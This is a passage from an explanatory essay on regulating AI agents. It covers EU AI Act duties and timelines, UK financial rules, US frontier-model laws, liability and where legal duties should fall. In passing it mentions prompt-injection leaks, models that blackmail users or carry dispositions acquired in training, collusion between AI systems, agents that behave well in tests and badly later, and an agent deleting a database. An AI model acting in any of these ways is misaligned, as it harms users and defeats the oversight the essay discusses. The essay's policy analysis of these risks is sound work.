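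Under the third row of the table, if the builder sells the agent only for travel and the logistics firm uses it to rank applicants, the firm has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The firm then owes a builder's duties, including designing the agent for oversight, even though it may have no access to the agent's code.

EU lawmakers tried to ease this problem in 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an amended Article 25 requires the original builder to help the new provider comply by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The builder has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the builder's product out of the high-risk class can therefore also release the builder from helping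 a customer who ignores that exclusion.

This rule is defensible because a builder who has ruled out recruitment shouldn't have to support it, and the firm could have bought a recruitment product instead. But a personnel manager using an agent may not realise that one new request has made her employer a provider. The builder could often prevent this by making the harness refuse such tasks, which would also make its exclusion more credible.

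### What applies now and what applies later

None of the high-risk duties are in force yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The table shows how the timetable affects the office agent and related systems.

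| Party | Main duties | Date they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform builders, and for the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks | 2 August 2025 |
| Builder of an agent that deals directly with people | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Builder of an agent for a listed use, such as recruitment | Test it, document it and design it for human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
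| Deployer of such an agent | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor it and keep logs | 2 December 2027 |
| Builder or deployer of high-risk AI in regulated products | Largely the same duties | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into specifications that companies can follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

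For now, the firm in Rotterdam can let the agent rank applicants without meeting the Act's high-risk duties. Other laws still apply, including data protection and employment law.

### What the model developer owes

Every developer of a general-purpose model must give builders the information they need to meet their own duties. The Act places additional duties on developers of the most capable models, which it regards as posing *systemic risk*. A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market or public health, safety or rights, and can spread widely through the products built on a model.

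The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how these developers can comply. It requires them to assess at least four risks: loss of control over the model, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks and decide, with a margin for uncertainty, whether the overall risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must restrict the model or hold it back until they have added safeguards and assessed it again.

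The Code requires developers to test what a model can do as part of a larger system with tools, and says their tests should be open-ended enough to reveal unexpected abilities. Gardhouse and colleagues take this to include running the model as an agent that pursues a goal through a sequence of actions, instead of asking it isolated questions. The Code also lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems as possible sources of risk.

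Developers must also divide these responsibilities internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. This makes a developer less likely to overlook a risk that falls between departments, but it does not settle who is responsible once the model is in another company's product.

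Signing the Code is voluntary, and its legal benefit is smaller than some accounts suggest. Under the Act, developers can use a code to demonstrate compliance, but only official standards create a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators assume a company complies unless they can show otherwise. The European Parliament's research service says the same, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates the presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models.

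The Code would probably do little about the Lisbon booking, because a wrong date that costs one person 260 euros is not a systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that risk management has to continue in deployment because a developer cannot test every customer's set-up. They find that the Code treats weak oversight as a source of risk but offers almost no measures specific to agents, such as emergency stops. They also doubt that developers are required to disclose enough about a model for a builder to design good oversight around it.

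Some problems belong with the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, a problem one developer can fix more reliably than a thousand builders each adding a filter. The EU has begun supervising developers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

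### Who has to oversee a high-risk agent

Article 14 requires builders to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The builder can put the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
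- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

This is close to Passi and Singh's four conditions for effective oversight. It also anticipates approval fatigue, although it only requires the builder to make awareness possible. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the list assumes, often wrongly, that people can follow an agent's actions in real time and reverse them afterwards.

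The builder also has to declare how accurate the system is. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, which makes sense for an image classifier whose output can be checked against labelled pictures. The meaning of accuracy is much less clear for an agent that has to balance several aims. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of allocating limited housing assistance, where efficiency, equity and local priorities may conflict. Ranking job applicants raises a similar difficulty, because employers can reasonably disagree about which candidate is best.

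As the deployer, the logistics firm must follow Article 26, which requires it to use the agent according to the builder's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The firm must monitor the agent, and if the agent appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the builder. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty generally does not cover private employers.

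According to Gardhouse and colleagues, these two articles leave a gap. Builders must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but nothing clearly requires deployers to carry out that oversight. They regard the duty to follow instructions as too general to cover complex oversight arrangements, and the duty to monitor as requiring only passive observation. This gap would be odd, since the deployer is the party closest to what the agent does.

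The Act also supports a stricter reading. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the human oversight measures in Article 14, so if the deployer has to follow the instructions, it has to carry out those measures. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for implementing the measures the provider indicates, which would make little sense if implementing them were optional.

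The stricter reading seems better, at least where a builder's instructions are specific. If the instructions require a trained recruiter to review every ranking before the firm rejects anyone, a firm that skips this review is not using the agent as instructed. No court has decided the question, and none can apply these duties before December 2027.

Even on this reading, how well the deployer's duty works depends on the quality of the instructions. A builder could write "ensure appropriate human supervision" and leave the firm to guess what that means. The Act also has no precise rule on workload. A properly trained recruiter might have to review 400 rankings in an afternoon and, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, approve most of the bad ones. The firm could still show that it had assigned a competent person with full authority.

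### Regulators who start from the activity

Financial regulators already license activities such as lending and making payments, so they can ask whether an agent is carrying out one of them. In November 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

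An FCA-regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they built the AI system or bought it. They must be able to show that they understand how autonomous it is, what risks it creates and which controls will manage those risks in real time. A bank therefore can't answer a complaint by saying the model came from another company, though it may try to recover its losses from that company afterwards.

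The FCA also warns technology companies that calling themselves "technology providers" does not exempt them. If the office agent's builder sold it in London and the agent initiated payments or recommended loans, the builder might need authorisation. This test depends on what the agent does, so the builder's sales material matters less than it does under the EU Act. The FCA intends to keep assessing such products as they change, which suits an agent that may gain new tools from month to month.

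The FCA also asks firms on the other side of a transaction to prepare for customers who send an agent. These firms need to work out how to recognise the agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a report that argues consumers need a way to grant agents authority that is limited, revocable and verifiable. The UK does not yet define an identity for agents, and the report raises the concern that private companies will develop incompatible standards.

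Existing financial rules may not be enough for AI agents. Payment Expert (2026) reports that in March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether payments by agents require changes to regulation, after previously insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. The FCA's Mills Review then concluded that the current framework is a strong foundation but will come under increasing pressure as AI begins to act for firms and consumers. According to Freshfields (2026), the review recommends a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation of that framework.

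In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called for risk-based approval triggers. These make an agent wait for a person's approval only when the risk is high enough. This approach fits the evidence that people review a few important decisions better than a long series of routine ones.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, takes a similar approach in every sector. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deployment, allocate responsibility clearly and choose checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. The framework is voluntary, so deployers are not required to follow this advice.

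These approaches cover different parts of the office agent's work. A financial regulator may look into the Lisbon payment, which falls outside the EU's high-risk rules, but it has no reason to examine how a logistics firm ranks job applicants.

### State laws aimed at large developers

Three US states have focused on companies that train the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

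SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. One of its scenarios involves agents, where a model acting without meaningful human oversight carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it also covers developers with revenue above $500 million. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the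 Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Under these laws, only the company that trained the office agent's model would have duties, unless the builder or the logistics firm were also a large developer. A developer's framework may still help the other two indirectly, for example by describing how the developer tests models with tools. The three laws deal with rare and very large harms and leave ordinary failures to other law. None of them requires anyone to put an approval prompt before a payment or to check how an agent ranks applicants.

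### Where the loss ends up

These rules mostly cover what companies must do before something goes wrong. Liability law determines who pays afterwards, and few courts have considered cases involving agents. In the Lisbon booking, someone has to pay for a room reserved for the wrong week. The hotel provided what the agent ordered. The model developer never saw the booking, and the builder may have disclaimed responsibility in its terms. If the harness showed the employee an approval prompt and she clicked "allow", everyone else can cite her approval in their own defence.

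The user who approved the agent's request may have been the person least able to prevent the loss. The builder chose what the prompt showed, and her employer chose the agent and its permissions. She had a few seconds to approve a request that looked correct. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, in which blame for an automated system's failure falls on a nearby human who had little control over it. An approval prompt can easily create one because it records that the user consented but not what information she lacked.

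Companies can also move responsibility by contract. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy as evidence that software suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management to their users. A small deployer usually has to accept a large supplier's terms, which may make the deployer responsible for testing something it cannot inspect.

Payment law offers some protection, but its categories fit agents badly. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that in the UK, a payment provider generally bears the loss when a customer did not authorise a transaction. Someone who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not approved any particular purchase, so it is unclear which purchases count as unauthorised. The loss could fall on the consumer, the AI developer, the payment provider or the merchant. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators might separate the initial permission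 to act within limits from later stages of authorisation. That would help when an agent exceeds its budget, but perhaps not when it stays within budget and buys the wrong thing.

The EU's revised directive on defective products covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make the manufacturer of a defective component liable along with the manufacturer of the whole, so an injured person might have a claim against both the builder and the model developer. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but it does not cover a purely financial loss, such as the Lisbon booking, or the loss of a company's database, as at PocketOS. The Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves most other claims to national law.

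At least one tribunal has held a business responsible for what its AI told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Its decisions do not bind other courts, and because the case concerned a company's own chatbot, it does not settle who pays when a customer's own agent makes the mistake.

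## Whether law should target models, applications or companies

The EU, financial regulators and US states have each chosen a different target for their rules. An AI law must decide whom it covers and what they must do, and it can use a different target for each. For example, it could cover companies based on how much they spend, then require them to test particular models. Most of the dispute is about coverage, and a popular view is that the law should cover applications, not models.

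### The case for targeting applications

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The harm an AI system does depends mainly on its tools, its permissions and the setting in which people use it.
2. Builders and deployers control the tools, permissions and setting.
3. Legal duties belong with whoever controls the source of the harm.

If all three hold, the law should place its duties on builders and deployers.

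Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* supports the premise about harm. They argue that defences against misuse should mainly lie outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, can catch a phishing message no matter who wrote it, while a model could avoid writing phishing messages only by refusing to write many ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor still think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, and they want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

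In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard compares the creator of a model to the developer of a web browser or word processor, who cannot ensure that nobody will use it for harm. If creators were liable for such harm, he argues, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could make general-purpose tools. He would instead regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

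A February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, adds a practical reason. As AI-Radar summarises the argument, people can copy a released model at almost no cost, so licences and restrictions burden the companies that comply while others ignore them. The article instead proposes sorting deployments by risk and placing heavier duties on the riskier ones. The rules for an office agent would then be light when it books a hotel and heavier when it ranks job applicants, and the company that trained its model would face none.

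### Harm that comes with the model

The setting explains many agent failures so far. The loss of PocketOS's database, for example, depended on an overly broad access token and poorly placed backups, and a much weaker model could have sent the same request. Changing the harness or the tools can also change how often a model breaks rules.

Still, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for models that reproduce memorised copyrighted text, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the application or its setting, and objects to blanket statements that exclude either. If O'Keefe is right, a law that never targets models will sometimes miss the best place to intervene.

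Some of the most severe risks depend heavily on a model's capability. A model that can find and exploit software flaws without expert help needs little more than a command line and a network connection. Millions of computers have both, so dangerous set-ups can no longer be distinguished from harmless ones by their tools. The model may still be unable to tell an attacker from a company testing its own systems. That is a reason to control who can use the model, and the developer is the first to decide whom to offer it to.

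A tendency to deceive could also come with the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that users can rarely detect a dangerous disposition that a model acquired in training, and may be its victims. It would make little sense to hold a user responsible for a model that blackmails her. Some of these dangers could also appear during training, before anyone has built an application.

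Controls on the model also have problems. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time and temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, including people using them for harmless tasks. Soon afterwards Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights (the trained parameters) of its new Kimi K3 model, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it.

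Published weights also cause problems for rules that target applications. Someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital builds and deploys the application himself, and he will ignore deployer duties such as filing a risk assessment. The law can punish him if the police catch him, but those duties will not stop him beforehand. The developer's last chance to reduce the risk is before publishing the weights.

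### What builders and deployers control

Builders and deployers control much of what an agent can reach. A deployer can give the agent a payment card with a low limit, and a builder can make the harness require approval before each payment. But neither can usually see how the developer trained the model or correct a flaw in its parameters. In his Fast Company Middle East article, Benjamin Laufer gives the example of a company whose software summarises doctors' notes. The company can test the summaries with clinicians, arrange human review and watch for errors, but it cannot easily identify vulnerabilities inherited from the model.

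Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar weakness in the EU AI Act. The Act expects builders and deployers to manage risks using information from the model developer, which may arrive late or lack detail. Builders and deployers may also lack the technical means to monitor an agent or override its actions, so a duty to oversee it would require more control than they have.

Companies that neither train the model nor build the agent also have some control over what the agent can do. PocketOS's cloud provider, for example, let a single request delete a database and its backups. Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers of the tools agents use generally fall outside the EU AI Act's main categories, so builders have to rely on contracts with them. The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, may draft voluntary template terms for these contracts.

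Rules that target applications also have to identify the application, which is hard when one agent does many jobs. An employee might use the office agent to book a train, draft a job advertisement and rank the applicants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers need to determine which of the past decade's policies still fit general-purpose AI and where it needs new ones.

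Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how broadly rules for AI applications can reach. Legislators seriously considered the bill until March 2025, and proposals in at least a dozen states had the same basic framework. It would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post, though they admit a court might have rejected that reading as absurd. A narrower definition would help, but somebody would still have to notice when an ordinary request to the office agent fell under the law.

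### Fixing a problem once or many times

Several parties can often prevent the same harm, so assigning duties to whoever has control does not settle which of them should act. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the *least cost avoider* principle from the economics of law, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

This principle sometimes favours regulating the model's developer, as when a model reveals personal data from its training. If 1,000 builders each added a filter and 95% succeeded, 50 applications would still leak data, whereas correcting the model would reach all 1,000 once they adopted the new version. The Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection also supports this, since nearly all of Claude's resistance came from the model and hardly any from the automatic reviewer around it.

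In other cases, the deployer can limit harm more easily than the model developer can. A payment card with a 300-euro limit caps the loss whichever model the agent uses, while training a model can't account for how much a particular company is willing to spend. Some corrections to a model, such as making it refuse to write emails, would also block too much legitimate work.

### How a safety rule can make a product less safe

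Putting duties on one company can also change what another company does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a game between a model developer and a builder who adapts the model for a particular field. It proceeds as follows:

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the builder, both or neither.
2. The two companies learn how they will share the revenue, which they may settle by bargaining.
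3. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance.
4. The builder sees the result, adds safety or performance if it wants to, and sells the product.

Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, only safety matters. If the developer brings safety to level β₀ and the builder raises it to β₁, their profits are

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

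builder: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine the two companies' costs. Because the costs grow with the square of the investment, each unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally and r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. With no rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. If the regulator then requires the builder to reach at least 0.45, the developer knows that the builder must meet that minimum even if it starts from nothing. By investing nothing, the developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.025 in revenue. The builder does all the work and stops at the legal minimum, so the rule lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.45.

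| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.45 for the builder | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| 0.60 for the builder | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.30 for the developer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.30 for the developer, 0.60 for the builder | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

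With these numbers, any minimum for the builder between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. A minimum of 0.60 makes it safer, but the developer still does very little and the builder earns nothing. When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both, safety rises and both companies earn more than with no rule. They could not reach this result by promising each other to invest more, because the builder moves last and would profit from breaking the promise. The developer would expect this and invest less from the start.

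Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without the rule, some weak rule on the builder backfires. A rule is weak if its minimum is no higher than the level the product would have reached without it. The effect persisted when the companies could bargain over revenue. Rules on the developer alone never backfired.

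The result depends on the strong assumptions that the two companies know each other's costs, that penalties are strict enough to ensure compliance, and that customers pay more for a safer product. The analysis also centres on one developer and one builder. In a competitive market, a builder could switch to a safer model, which would make it harder for developers to cut back on safety.

The most doubtful assumption is that the builder can make up for whatever safety the developer leaves out. The builder of the medical software may be unable to repair an inherited flaw, however much it spends. If the law required the repair, the builder would have to find a better model or leave the market, and either would give the developer a reason to invest in safety. The builder can also undo some of the developer's safety work, since further training sometimes weakens a model's safeguards. Laufer and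 colleagues acknowledge this possibility but do not model it.

Laufer says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It gives legislators a reason to check what developers would do if only applications had to meet a standard. In the model, a high standard for applications would avoid the drop in safety, but the same standard may be high for travel agents and low for hospitals. In one of the paper's examples, a common minimum standard for builders in three fields lowered safety in all three.

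### Training compute as a first filter

A law that covers only some models needs a way to select them. The most common measure is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. About a thousand Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, would take about a year to perform that many at full speed.

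Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend this measure as an initial filter. Models that take more computation to train tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the amount before training begins, and the companies that rent out the chips can help to verify it without learning how the model works. The threshold also spares small developers, because training at this scale is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

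A model that crosses the compute threshold should receive closer scrutiny, such as notification to a regulator and tests of dangerous capabilities, and the test results should determine which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler do not want compute thresholds to govern risks such as discrimination in hiring, which depend largely on how people apply a model. An arbitrary threshold is tolerable if crossing it only leads to closer scrutiny, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that policymakers chose 10²⁶ rather arbitrarily.

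Training compute is still a crude guide to risk. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to increase risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Compute is an even less reliable guide for agents because they can gain capability after training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁵ and still fall below the EU's threshold.

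Computing power spent at run time has a similar effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which did better on many tasks when it had more time to reason. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less computing power to train.

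Training has also become harder to define. The EU's total includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that later stages took 10% to 20% of the total. Regulators must also decide whether to count failed runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release.

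Regulators could try to measure run-time computing instead, but this is difficult because it is unclear where one run ends and another begins. As Osogami (2025) explains in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, an agent may save a result and reuse it later, and several agents may independently work on the same problem.

The law could instead cover a model once somebody finds a dangerous capability in it. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for one. A compute threshold avoids that incentive because it applies before anyone knows the test results. This makes it useful for deciding which models to examine first, but low compute is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

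### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover large developers as companies. In their sample wording, it would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They limit the proposal to new and severe risks from the most advanced systems and leave room for other laws on particular uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan favor regulating companies mainly because companies change more slowly than models. Regulators can approve each drug because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks because the safety of a widely used system depends on continuous work by the company behind it. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety is often not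 a property of the model, but conclude that the law should cover the large developers that will probably run the most widely used systems.

Regulating the company also addresses dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee who might sabotage its safety systems or a foreign government that might steal a method for training powerful models. Regulating the company also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. The company could report regularly on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and report separately before any decision that would greatly increase either.

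A company might try to avoid coverage by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such an attempt would be obvious among so few firms. They have no comparable answer for small companies with dangerous systems. They write that if highly capable models spread widely, covering the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough.

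Gardhouse and colleagues make the same criticism of the laws in California and New York. An office agent from a company with 20 employees may have access to thousands of customers' email accounts, and the company's research budget does not indicate how much damage the agent could do. California's law combines a revenue test with a compute threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such mixed designs a sensible intermediate step. But the compute threshold still doesn't cover small builders, because they usually license their models from someone else.

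### Counting unsupervised actions

Osogami would regulate agents by how long they act without human involvement, to prevent human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes rather than ordinary mistakes. Builders can forbid obviously dangerous actions, but a long series of permitted actions could still lead somewhere dangerous. Regulators can't check for this by observing the state of the whole world, but they can count the agent's actions.

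In its simplest form, the rule extends the limit one action at a time. If experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, an agent may take T actions before it must consult a person. When agents work together, the limit applies to their combined actions. A developer or deployer would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe, and a regulator would decide whether to allow the deployment.

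The number of actions is a poor measure of ordinary harm. PocketOS lost its database to a single request, while an agent can read thousands of files without changing anything. Osogami suggests counting only actions with effects outside the agent, which would exclude the file reads but would not have prevented the database loss. The rule also depends on the person who reviews the agent's work when it reaches the limit. After a long series of prompts, many people approve without reading, and the agent can then continue unchecked.

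Collecting the evidence would also be slow. If n independent runs of a given length finish without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million clean runs, and the regulator would need new evidence for each longer limit. Osogami intends the rule to slow the spread of autonomous agents. But an agent that behaves well in tests and badly later could still pass.

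The information that Osogami wants developers and deployers to submit could be useful even without the counting rule. A regulator would learn more about an office agent from a list of its permitted actions and the points at which a person must intervene than from the size of its model.

### Supervising agents after release

An agent can change after a regulator has assessed it. If the builder connects the office agent to the company's payroll in October, an assessment from May is a poor guide to what the agent might now do. An article in Fortune (2026) asks how anyone could predict, at certification, what a system might do with a tool that does not yet exist. It proposes a "safety management system" based on continuous evaluation in real use, and compares this to how society regulates driving and medicine.

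Gardhouse and colleagues trace the problem to what they call *artifact-centric* regulation, which treats a model or system as a bounded object with fairly stable risks. An agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, which can change while its stated purpose stays the same. They recommend that regulators keep track of how agents behave over time and pool the information they already collect under the AI Act. They also suggest using existing laws that govern an agent's surroundings, such as contract law, tort law and financial regulation.

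Continuous supervision requires staff that regulators may not have. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, in units that also covered robotics and research. METR, a private organisation with the narrower job of testing AI models, mainly for risks from agents, employed 30 people. The AI Office offered senior technical staff base pay equivalent to $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR.

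After release, a rule could require builders to report important changes, such as new access to payments or personnel files, and deployers to report serious incidents. This would be more practical than having a regulator read every agent's traces, which it could not do even with more staff. People would also have good reason to object to that monitoring, since traces contain their messages and personal data. The law would still have to name the builder and the deployer responsible, so supervision after release can only supplement the other approaches.

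### Which layer suits which risk

No single target suits every risk. The table lists who seems best placed to reduce some of them, based on who can prevent the harm most cheaply and reliably.

| Risk | Best placed to reduce it | Main measure | Who else can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent pays for the wrong hotel dates | Builder | Show the dates and their source before payment | Deployer, by limiting the card |
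| A planted instruction makes an agent leak customer records | Builder and deployer | Keep records away from agents that read outside text | Developer, by training the model to resist |
| A model reveals personal data from its training | Developer | Remove the data or correct the model | Builder, by filtering replies |
| An agent deletes a live database | Deployer and cloud provider | Narrow credentials, separate backups and delayed deletion | Builder, by checking destructive commands |
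| An agent ranks job applicants unfairly | Deployer and builder | Test the rankings on the employer's own applicants | Developer, by reporting known biases |
| A model helps someone carry out a cyberattack | Developer and model host | Test the capability before release, limit access and watch for misuse | Owners of the systems under attack |
| An insider sabotages a developer's safety systems | Developer, as a company | Vet staff and control internal access | Regulator, by inspecting the company |

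Rules on applications work well for the mistaken payment, because the builder chooses what the user sees and the deployer knows how much it can afford to lose. A duty on the model's developer would add little, because the model cannot detect that the conference has moved if the calendar is out of date.

The law should make both model developers and agent builders responsible for preventing leaks of records. Training can make an agent much less likely to obey a planted instruction, and only the developer can provide that protection to every customer at once. But some attacks will still succeed, and the size of the leak depends on which records the agent can reach. If the law placed the whole duty on builders, developers might spend less on making their models resist attacks, as in Laufer and colleagues' game.

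Rules on applications do least to prevent models from helping with cyberattacks, because the attacker chooses the application. The developer can test for the capability before release, and whoever hosts the model can look for suspicious use across an account. Narayanan and Kapoor think reviewing an account is easier than judging one request at a time, since an investigator may have hundreds of requests to compare and sometimes evidence of an actual attack. But if the attacker runs a downloaded copy, no host sees the requests. The best remaining defence is for the owners of systems that might be attacked to find and fix flaws before the attacker finds them.
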